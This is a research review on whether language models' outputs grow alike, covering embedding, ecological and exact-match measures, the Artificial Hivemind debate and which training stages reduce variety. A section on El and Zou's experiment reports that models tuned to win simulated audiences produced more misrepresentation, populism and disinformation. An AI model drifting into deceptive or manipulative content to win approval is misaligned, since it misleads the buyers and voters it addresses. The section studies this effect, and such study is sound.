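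The two firms could also each become more varied yet end up with identical mixes of styles. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, a remedy proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, raises the reward of good but rare answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely. In their experiments, it improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. If both firms used it and counted every style that scores at least 1.0 as good, each would write a third of its listings in each style.

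The table compares these cases using the effective number of kinds, the measure from ecology. The last column shows the result for the two firms' listings combined, with equal numbers from each.

| Case | Distance between firms | Effective styles, first firm | Effective styles, second firm | Effective styles, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Same taste, β = 1 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
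| Same taste, β = 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Different tastes, β = 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| No preference, β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| No preference, no penalty, firms settle on different styles | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| All good styles made equally likely | 0.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The last column shows how much variety readers see when they shop at both firms, which depends on both the distance between the firms and the variety within each. When tastes differ, the firms move apart, but readers still see less variety than before because each firm has narrowed. This loss is easy to see with only two firms, but hundreds of narrow firms serving hundreds of different tastes could still add up to a varied market.

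### How closely real training follows the formula

The formula describes the end point of perfect training. Real projects such as AdLlama stop short of that point, but there is some evidence that the formula is still a fair guide. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) used it to predict what a model would become under a new reward without training on that reward. When the new reward was a weighted sum of rewards they had already trained on, the prediction captured most of the gain from real training. Its errors were often no larger than the difference between two training runs.

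They also trained 20 versions of one small Qwen model, each rewarded for a different automatic measure of the text, such as formality, readability or variety of vocabulary. The models varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. Firms that tune the same starting model to different metrics may therefore end up with models that are more alike than their metrics are. This matters because so many of the known commercial projects start from Qwen. However, the rewards in this experiment were simple formulas, and nobody has repeated it with clicks or sales.

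Two of their training recipes discard the scale of the reward, so a model moves about as far from its starting point whether the reward gaps are large or small. Under such a recipe, a mild preference for funny listings, with a lead of 0.03, could change the two firms' models about as much as a lead of 0.3.

The penalty may also be weaker than a firm believes. There are too many possible texts to calculate the KL divergence exactly, so training programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined four common methods of doing this and found that only one pushes the model in the right direction on average. With another, the penalty's average effect is zero, so a firm could set a β and still train almost as if there were no penalty. In tests on maths problems with Qwen and Llama models, this method was unstable, and a different one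 made training collapse. The method that GRPO made popular trained stably, although it doesn't optimize the intended objective.

A model's starting point can matter more than the formula implies. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with three versions of a small Qwen model that produced a target sequence 8.0%, 0.3% and 0.0% of the time. All three then trained on the same reward for producing it. Only the 8.0% version learned to, and it ended up doing so more than 90% of the time. Under the formula, with a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the 0.3% version would have reached 98%. But a model learns only from text it writes during training, and it may write a rare kind of text too seldom to learn from it. A larger model that started at 3.5% did learn to produce the sequence, after a delay. Two firms' models could therefore keep writing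 differently for the same audience because one of them almost never produces the style that audience rewards.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that, in two openly documented training pipelines, different models' answers continued to grow more alike in meaning during preference training. In form, the answers became more alike in some respects and less alike in others. However, these models were trained on general preferences, not those of any firm's customers.

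### Two models, one simulated audience

The closest experiment to the two-firm example is El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*, which trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for the same three markets: sales, elections and social media. The models wrote pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and posts about news articles. Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A model wrote two messages about each item, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them.

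El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever message most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. Neither method uses the KL-penalised objective. If funny listings always won and both firms' models copied the winners perfectly, one round of imitation would raise the share of funny listings from 30% to 51% and reduce the distance from 0.50 to 0.35. This is moderate pressure, roughly equivalent to β = 0.34.

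After the models were trained, GPT-4o checked their messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged. Where two figures follow the arrow, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback. The gaps are the differences between the two models' rates.

| Content | Qwen | Llama | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 → 1.43, 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.41, 2.60 | 1.37 → 0.98, 1.33 |
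| Populism in elections | 26.69 → 30.01, 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.45, 24.97 | 3.67 → 5.56, 4.90 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 → 6.97, 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41, 6.41 | 0.62 → 0.56, 0.82 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 → 1.69, 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.24, 1.37 | 0.62 → 0.45, 0.49 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 → 3.97, 4.79 | 7.78 → 6.64, 5.53 | 6.12 → 2.67, 0.74 |

Misrepresentation and populism rose in both models. Populism rose faster in Qwen, which already had more of it, so the models moved further apart even though both changed in the same direction. Disinformation on social media rose by 139% and 189% in Qwen under the two methods, but fell by 15% and 29% in Llama. Because Qwen started with little of it and Llama with a lot, these opposite changes narrowed the gap, and under text feedback they nearly closed it. This pattern is consistent with two models moving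 toward the same optimum from opposite sides.

This one case supports only limited conclusions. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country, instead of by biography. Populism rose again in both models under both methods. Disinformation on social media fell by 12% in Qwen under rejection fine-tuning and rose by 77% under text feedback, while in Llama it fell by 25% and 3% respectively. Some of the changes also involve very few messages. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation under rejection fine-tuning was from about 9 pitches to about 15 out of 1,024, and the same training barely improved Qwen's sales, so it is hard to attribute the extra pitches to what the audience wanted.

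The simulated audience may introduce a shared bias of the kind described above, because one language model played every member. El and Zou acknowledge that such an audience may favour text that matches its own style. They did test one of the trained models, the Llama model trained with text feedback, on people, who preferred its sales pitches to those of the untrained model in 520 of 925 comparisons. At least some of what the model learned therefore appealed to humans too.

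The main limitation is that El and Zou measured harmful content, not similarity. Two models can make false claims equally often without sharing a sentence or an idea, and their harmless messages could have become more alike without changing these rates. Testing premise 3 would require comparing what Qwen and Llama write about the same product before and after training. It would also require a matched baseline in which both models learn to imitate randomly chosen messages, because any extra training might change how similar they are. A further run that gave Llama a different audience would show whether the two models move apart when tastes differ. El and Zou have released their simulated markets, so other researchers could run all three versions.

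## How similar language models' answers are, and how similarity is measured

Comparing how El and Zou's Qwen and Llama models describe the same kettle, before and after training, would require a measure of similarity. Researchers mostly use three kinds, and two texts can be similar on one measure and very different on another.

### Three measures

The most common measure relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. If each list is an arrow, texts about related things have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

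cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of the arrow. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If three kettle listings have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the three pairs score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, an average of 0.79. To compare two models that wrote 50 listings each, researchers average over all 2,500 pairs that take one listing from each model.

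Cosine similarity mostly reflects what a text is about. In a test with 90 pairs of chatbot answers, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports a correlation of 0.417 between cosine similarity and people's ratings of how alike the answers were in meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.606. Cosine similarity had no significant correlation with people's ratings of how alike the answers were in form, which depended heavily on whether both answers used lists. If the three shops from the start of this report all switched to bullet points, the average cosine similarity between their texts might barely change.

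The effective number of kinds, the measure from ecology, can count ideas as well as styles. Suppose someone sorts 100 kettle slogans by their main idea. If half praise speed and half praise quietness, the effective number is 2. If 88 praise speed and the other twelve each have an idea of their own, it is 1.9. The numbers are almost the same even though one idea dominates only the second collection, so it helps to report the share of the most common idea too. The number also depends on how finely the slogans are sorted. "Boils in a minute" and "ready before your toast" could count as one idea or two, and counting them as two gives a higher number.

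Exact matching is simpler because it doesn't require choosing an embedding model or deciding what counts as an idea. If four models each name a tree and the answers are oak, oak, oak and maple, three of the six pairs match and oak has a 75% share. But this method treats near matches as mismatches, and it is useless for whole listings, which almost never match word for word.

The choice of measure can change whose answers appear more similar. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and models on market-research prompts. On sentence completion, people ranked highest for how evenly they spread their vocabulary, but only average on the chance that two randomly chosen words would be the same. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ranks 38 models by how much their repeated answers vary,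 once with embeddings and once by how well a compression program can use the overlap between answers to shrink them. The two rankings order 115 of the 703 pairs of models differently.

### Seventy models and a hundred requests

The best-known study of similarity between models is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that trained AdLlama. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They then gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, with settings that allow a lot of randomness.

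For each model and request, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of the model's 50 answers. Across the 25 models they describe in detail, this average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by companies on different continents, scored 0.81.

Two of the examples resemble work a marketing department might give a model. Asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two models gave the same line: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The mottos match more closely than the iPhone descriptions, but they are weaker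 evidence because both models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The iPhone descriptions suggest that two sellers using models from rival suppliers could publish overlapping text before either had tuned its model, though hand-picked examples can't show how often that would happen.

Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely among answers that people rated about equally good, and strong tuning would magnify such mismatches.

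### The missing baseline

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues randomly paired answers to different requests, and all of these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. An average of 0.8 looks extreme next to that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) object that this is far too low a baseline. It compares, for example, an introduction to an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible descriptions of the same phone case would score higher, whoever wrote them, because both would be about phone cases.

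They built a stricter comparison from answers that the original team had shared with them, written by 43 of the models. They looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways:

| How they sorted answers into ideas | Requests | Median similarity of different-idea pairs | Share above 0.8 |
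|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping nearby embeddings | 50 | 0.72 | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5 reading the text | 15 | 0.70 | 20% |

A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't establish that two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues also used Claude's labels to test how well cosine similarity distinguishes pairs that share an idea from pairs that don't. Given one pair of each kind, cosine similarity is higher for the pair that shares an idea about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

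The matched baseline would be people's answers to the same requests, which the original study did not collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests but did not use them because they suspected that most were AI-written. Their comparison is only a partial substitute, because all the answers in it come from models. If the models share a style, it would also raise the similarity scores of pairs of answers that express different ideas.

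#### One river, few weavers

The critique also covers the most widely seen result in *Artificial Hivemind*, a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models. The paper described the metaphors as forming just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Two other sets of answers instead show one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. For the first set, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. There were 37 different comparisons. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors and weavers in 13.6%, behind sculptors and pickpockets. In the second set, 2,150 answers from the original team's models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

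Even with that correction, the models don't look especially inventive. The effective number of comparisons across all 750 answers was 6.2, but much of the variety came from a few models that listed several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9, slightly below the 2 that two equal clusters would give.

Time was also a favourable example because it had the second-highest concentration on a single idea among twelve topics. The most common idea appeared in 68% of sampled answers about time and 23% of those about nature. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a human sample might also favour that metaphor. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues now describe two "visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional plot and state that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

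#### What survives

Some of the original evidence holds up. One of the original tests compared repeated answers from the same model, and 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas. The higher rate is more direct evidence that models repeat themselves than that different models give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduced the within-model result with the newer models they tested, whose answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805.

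Jiang and colleagues also tested how similar different models' answers are. For each request, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked out the 50 most alike and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model's answers were unlike every other model's. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22, the same as for a random draw of 50 answers, if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. By this rough guide, the models overlap but are far from interchangeable.

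Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish an artificial hivemind, which leaves open whether better evidence would.

### Comparing models with people

A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) supplied some of the missing human answers. It took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from a public collection in which volunteers had written about three answers to each prompt. The study generated 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 models and used the same embedding model as *Artificial Hivemind*.

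Answers from two different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.857 for repeated answers from one model. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than people's. The eight exceptions all involved one of two very small models whose text broke down outside English. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque, one of the three languages the models translated into worst.

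Between-model similarity is 0.75, only 0.09 higher than the similarity between people's answers. Most of the raw score therefore comes from answering the same question, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected. Without the human baseline, comparing 0.75 with the score of about 0.11 for unrelated answers would suggest that the models are nearly copying each other.

Length could explain part of that difference, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues checked this for repeated answers from the same model by cutting every text to 500 characters and counting shared four-character strings, a method that needs no embeddings. The models' answers still overlapped about twice as much as people's did. The researchers did not run that check on pairs of different models. All 23 models were also open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the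 result may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

In an earlier study, *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) limited the effect of length and layout by choosing tasks with short, structured answers. They gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests, which asked for unusual uses of an object such as a fork or a hammer, a chain of associations from a starting word, and ten words as unrelated as possible. The models individually did as well as people or better, but their answers were much more alike than people's. This held when Wenger and Kenett kept only one model from each of seven developers, so similarities between models from the same developer, such as the two Qwen models with the same motto, can't account for it. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's.

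As a result, when a shop asks a model for a slogan, the suggestion may look more original than anything the staff wrote, yet be much the same as the one a rival shop gets from its own model.

### One word at a time

Exact matching avoids the dispute over embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree, a cheese or a painter, and added a 96th request simply to pick a word. Each model answered each request eight times. The cosine similarity between two different tree names would probably be fairly high just because both are trees. Under exact matching, "oak" and "maple" score zero, so answers don't count as similar merely because they respond to the same request, and there is no need to choose a similarity threshold.

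In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of all answers, and in 28 of the 96 categories it made up at least 80%. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools, and rose 92% for flowers. Answers for virtues were more varied, and the most common, honesty, made up 23%. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

Exact matching still needs a comparable human baseline, because people also often name oak when asked for a tree. Parikh used published records of the first answer that US students gave when asked to list members of a category. Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared. On average, the top answer made up 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's, and only 31% of people said oak. The two exceptions were occupations, where models and people were almost level,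 and countries, because 66% of the students named the United States and the models almost never did.

With eight answers per model, the results reflect both how much each model repeats itself and how similar the models are to each other. To isolate the similarity between models, Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer then made up 75% of the models' answers, compared with 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is imperfect because the students had listed as many examples as they could, about twenty years earlier, while the models gave a single word. But the students were a fairly narrow group, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers.

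Avoiding the obvious answer adds little variety if models choose the same alternative. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian. Two firms that each ask a model for something less predictable could still get the same answer.

#### How much models differ

The census also measures how much each model's answers differ from the others'. An answer's surprisal is −log₂ of its probability among the other models' answers, so an answer that half of them give scores 1 bit and one that an eighth of them give scores 3. Average surprisal ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, which means other models were typically about twenty times less likely to give Phi-4's answers than Claude Opus 4.5's. The main models from US and Chinese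 developers averaged 1.54 and 1.59 respectively, while models tuned to play characters or built by online communities averaged 2.50.

Some of that individuality is only randomness. WizardLM-2, one of the community favourites, scored 3.04 under normal settings. When Parikh turned the randomness down to its minimum, its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of any model. Claude Fable 5 differed more consistently. It named gouda as its cheese all eight times, when the usual answer was cheddar. A firm that wants to sound different from its rivals would benefit more from a consistent preference like that than from a model that picks more randomly from the same list of answers.

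#### From words to whole texts

Parikh tested whether asking for one-word answers had caused the agreement. Without that requirement, oak was still the answer in 95% of replies. But the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, perhaps because "Picasso" is easier to give as one word.

A product listing involves many choices, so two models that usually agree on each one can still write different listings. If they make ten independent choices and match on each with a probability of 0.9, they match on all ten only 35% of the time. One-word answers also lack the tone, layout and argument that might make three shops' listings feel the same.

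### Similar content, different form

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* covers more of what readers would notice. It compares full answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts on 25 measures, and puts each on a common scale:

N = (random distance − between-model distance) / (random distance − within-model distance)

The random distance is the average distance between answers drawn from any prompt and any model. N is 1 if two models' answers are no further apart than two answers from a single model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random answers. For cosine similarity, the average distance is 0.895 for random answers, 0.176 for answers from two models and 0.101 for answers from a single model, so N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91.

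| Feature of the answer | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.91 |
| Information, sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Whether it uses lists | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Shared words and phrases (BLEU score) | 0.34 |
| Whether it uses headings | 0.24 |
| Type of opening | 0.12 |
| Type of closing | 0.10 |

The values are best read as a ranking, because the random distance is a looser reference for features that hardly depend on the prompt. Read that way, the models mostly agree on content but keep their own habits for beginning, ending and wording an answer. Burtch found the reverse in Kaggle code, where the literal text converged but the underlying approach did not. The results are compatible, because Burtch's contestants chose their own approach, whereas these models had to supply both the ideas and the words.

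Homogenization strictly means a fall in variety, so high similarity alone doesn't show it, and the evidence on whether models are converging over time is mixed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compares 15 open-weight models released from 2024 to 2026. It finds that individual models have become more repetitive on most measures, but that different models have moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Different models have moved closer by cosine similarity and in their use of lists, where the distance between them fell by 40%, while the way they end their answers has diverged even more sharply. Parikh likewise finds no overall trend towards conformity across successive releases from the major developers, after accounting for differences between small and large models.

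### What is established about different models

Different models give more similar answers to short, open-ended requests than different people do. Davey and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett, and Parikh each found this with different tasks and different people, and the result for one-word answers doesn't use embeddings, so an error in any one measure is unlikely to explain the finding. The size of the difference is much less certain. It is modest when measured by the cosine similarity of full answers, and about fourfold when measured by the effective number of one-word answers. There is good evidence that models' answers are similar in content, but much less that they are similar in style.

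These studies used general-purpose models, so they don't test whether tuning to clicks or sales makes models more alike. But they show that models not tuned to clicks can already average 0.75 similarity on ordinary requests, so a test of premise 3 needs scores from before tuning.

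## Which stage of training makes models alike

General-purpose models already give more similar answers than people do, so two shops that use models from different developers may publish similar listings before either has measured any clicks. If that similarity comes from how the developers trained the models, changing the shops' metrics would do little to reduce it. This explanation is the strongest alternative to the shared-metric one, but researchers who favour it disagree about whether pretraining, instruction tuning or reward training is responsible.

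### Similar answers before any reward

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed two model families from the Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 (which builds on Meta's Llama 3.1). The institute publishes a copy of each model after instruction tuning, after preference training on pairs of answers, and after reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify as correct, such as the solution to a maths problem. Each copy answered each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a copy's answers to the same request.

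| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion weights | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion weights | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Most of the final score is already present before any reward training. The requests that drew the most uniform answers after instruction tuning were largely the same as those that drew them at the end of training.

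Later training stages added little to Olmo's scores but raised Tülu's by 0.08 to 0.10. Tülu's rise is sizeable, since in Davey and colleagues' tests, one model's repeated answers scored only 0.20 higher than different people's answers.

These figures measure repetition within a single model's outputs. Parikh compared different models and found that instruction tuning moved a model's one-word answers toward those of other models more than any other training stage did, although pretrained models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories.

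### Teaching a model a new metaphor

Instruction tuning might create the similarity, or it might bring out preferences the model picked up in pretraining. To find out which, Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights themselves. They used 950 general examples, none about metaphors, and added 30 metaphors to teach the format "[topic] is a ...". None of the 30 used the five topics the researchers planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images they expected to see.

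The tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. It had clear favourites that it could not have copied from the 30 examples. In one version of the experiment, it compared time to a river in 57% of its metaphors on that topic, and nostalgia to a photograph in 79%.

Next, the researchers added a single metaphor for each topic and trained the model again from the start. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic, compared with only 1% to 12% for the sixth most common image. The model did not learn implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon, and kept writing about rivers. For time, it needed five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to learn it.

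Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. However, their repetition test suggests a weaker conclusion. Seven copies of an example saying that time is a sandwich make up about 0.7% of the training set, although the model went through the whole set 14 times. If that small share can teach a model the idea, pretraining makes some ideas easier to learn than others but doesn't rule many out.

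### What pretrained models already prefer

Fortier and colleagues also tested pretrained models. Given only the start of a sentence about a metaphor for time, the models produced varied and often messy continuations. When the researchers began the text with the chatbot-style opening "Sure! Happy to help.", the answers became more alike. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of answers, while Olmo and Alibaba's Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. In all three models, the most common metaphor for doubt was a shadow, and for language, a bridge. Models from three developers therefore had some of the same most common metaphors before any instruction tuning. Their most common metaphors for nostalgia differed: a time machine for Llama, a blanket for Olmo and a ghost for Qwen.

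But the prompt had a large effect. When it gave three well-known metaphors as examples, 82% of the answers about time compared it to a river. With three less conventional examples, 27% did, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images. The researchers' instruction tuning also changed Llama's usual image for language from a bridge to a map. On this evidence, a model learns both clichés and fresher metaphors in pretraining, and instruction tuning makes it write the common ones by default.

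*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar account of tasks that ask for a random choice. Instruction tuning makes a model settle on a pattern of answers that the pretrained model could already produce, and preference training sharpens that pattern. With a suitable prompt, a pretrained Olmo 2 model's answers also predicted those of instruction-tuned Tülu 3 models, which belong to a different family. Developers could therefore arrive at similar models without sharing any tuning data. However, the researchers searched for the prompt that gave the closest match, so the match is less surprising. For random colour names and one-word metaphors about time, none of their 100 prompts gave a good match.

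There is also evidence that instruction tuning creates habits. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares how 15 pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions respond when asked for a number. Only the tuned models avoided round numbers. Tuning also made each model concentrate its answers on a few numbers, but these differed from model to model, and the pretrained version did not predict them.

### The case against preference training

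An older line of research attributes the similarity between models to reinforcement learning, the training stage that most resembles outcome tuning. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made this case in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained models to summarize text and found that reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied in both wording and meaning, according to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025).

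Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, introduced the term "generative monoculture" for when a model's answers to a task vary less than the human writing it learned from. They had models write reviews of 742 books and compared these with readers' reviews on Goodreads, using a program that scores how positive a text is. The table gives the share of books whose reviews had average positivity scores above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

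| Who wrote the reviews | Training after pretraining | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 | None | 5.9% |
| Vicuna | Instruction tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Instruction tuning and reward training | 82.1% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 100%. Telling Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person reduced its figure to 58.1%, still far above the figure for human readers.

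Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat were tuned separately from the same pretrained model, using different data and different training methods, so the difference between them doesn't cleanly show the effect of a training stage. Vicuna also learned from conversations that people had with ChatGPT, so some of its enthusiasm may come indirectly from ChatGPT's reward training. The comparison with the pretrained model is more reliable. Pretrained Llama 2 was about as critical as human readers, so something after pretraining must have made Llama 2 Chat so positive.

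Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) also found models narrowing in the same direction. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, they asked pretrained and tuned models from eight families for the best answers to climate change and sorted the replies into 48 topics. On average, tuning made renewable energy much more common in the replies and social, political and economic change less common. The odds that a reply mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the largest tuned models as for the smaller pretrained ones. In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, tuning favoured universal basic income over landlord reform. Peter and colleagues compared only pretrained and finished models, so their results could come from instruction tuning, preference training or both.

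*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compares the smaller Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, which were built on different pretrained models, stage by stage. The average distance in meaning between their answers was 0.252 after instruction tuning, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Preference training removed about a third of the distance left after instruction tuning. Over the same stages, the two models moved further apart in their use of headings and in how they opened and closed their answers.

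This is the best evidence so far that training two different models on broadly similar preferences can make their outputs more similar. But it covers only one pair of models from one institute, and no control group received the same amount of training without the preferences.

### The data can matter more than the method

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that which stage reduces variety most depends on the training data. They studied three lines of Olmo 3 models that start from the same pretrained model. Think is trained to reason step by step, Instruct is trained to answer directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Across 15 tasks, they measured the average distance in meaning between 16 answers to each prompt. The changes below are in percentage points of the pretrained model's variety.

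| Line | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think's instruction tuning used reasoning written by just two other models, whereas Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct also started as a copy of Think's instruction-tuned model, so training on broader data restored some of the variety Think had lost. This recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that instruction tuning only reveals what pretraining put there.

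It also suggests that two developers' models could become alike if the developers take their examples from the same few models. Their own models may pick up the same habits, including any that reward training gave the originals, so similarity that appears during instruction tuning could have come from another developer's reward training.

RL-Zero's 93% doesn't rule out reward training as a cause of similarity between models, because the training had little effect on those models in other respects, and a stronger reward might act differently. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. In story writing, they kept almost all of the pretrained model's variety, but a judging model preferred their stories only about half the time.

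### More good answers, less variety among them

Losing variety is sometimes harmless, because some of it comes from bad answers, which differ from one another in many ways. Shypula and colleagues therefore counted only answers that were good enough and different in meaning. On 108 open-ended programming tasks, they treated a program as good enough if it ran without errors, and two programs as different if they gave different results on the same inputs.

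By this measure, preference-tuned models offered more variety than pretrained or instruction-tuned ones, although their output was less varied when only the programs that ran were compared. Suppose a pretrained model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and all 20 do different things. If a tuned model writes 100, of which 80 run and do 40 different things, it offers twice as many distinct working programs. Shypula and colleagues found the same overall advantage in story writing, where another language model judged quality and similarity.

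A shop choosing one listing from ten drafts benefits when more of them are usable. But shoppers see only the published listings, which have all passed some check, so variety among good texts is the better measure of homogenization.

How much of that variety disappears depends on the task. In the tests by Karouzos and colleagues, less than 10% of the loss on one set of coding problems remained after they removed wrong answers. The figure was 57% to 64% for maths and 83% for following precise instructions about a text's form. Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers could not split the loss this way. Stories from both finished models beat the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons by a judging model, but the effective number of different stories in a batch of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Advertising copy is probably closer to stories than to code, since many quite different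 ads can be good.

### Does preference training change style?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that tuning doesn't make the familiar AI style any worse. Mahapatra compared how often models and people used 24 features, including headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". In four pairs of pretrained and tuned models, the difference in average overuse was not statistically significant (p > 0.25).

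This result is weak evidence of no effect. Average overuse rose in three of the four pairs, and in a small Olmo model it rose from 8 to 105 times the human rate. With only 24 features, a few of which had enormous values, the test could easily have missed a real change. According to Mahapatra, only two of the tuned models were trained with rewards based on human feedback. Overuse rose in one of those and fell slightly in the other. Each pair also compares a pretrained model with a finished one, so instruction tuning could have caused or hidden a change.

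### What carries over to clicks and sales

The reinforcement learning in Olmo and Tülu rewarded things like correct maths, not the choice of a metaphor for time, so it is unsurprising that this stage hardly changed answers to open-ended requests. Where the reward did apply, the effect could be large. Karouzos and colleagues report that on the school maths problems, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety from Instruct. A click reward scores the wording of an ad directly, so the maths result may be a better guide to outcome tuning than the open-ended results.

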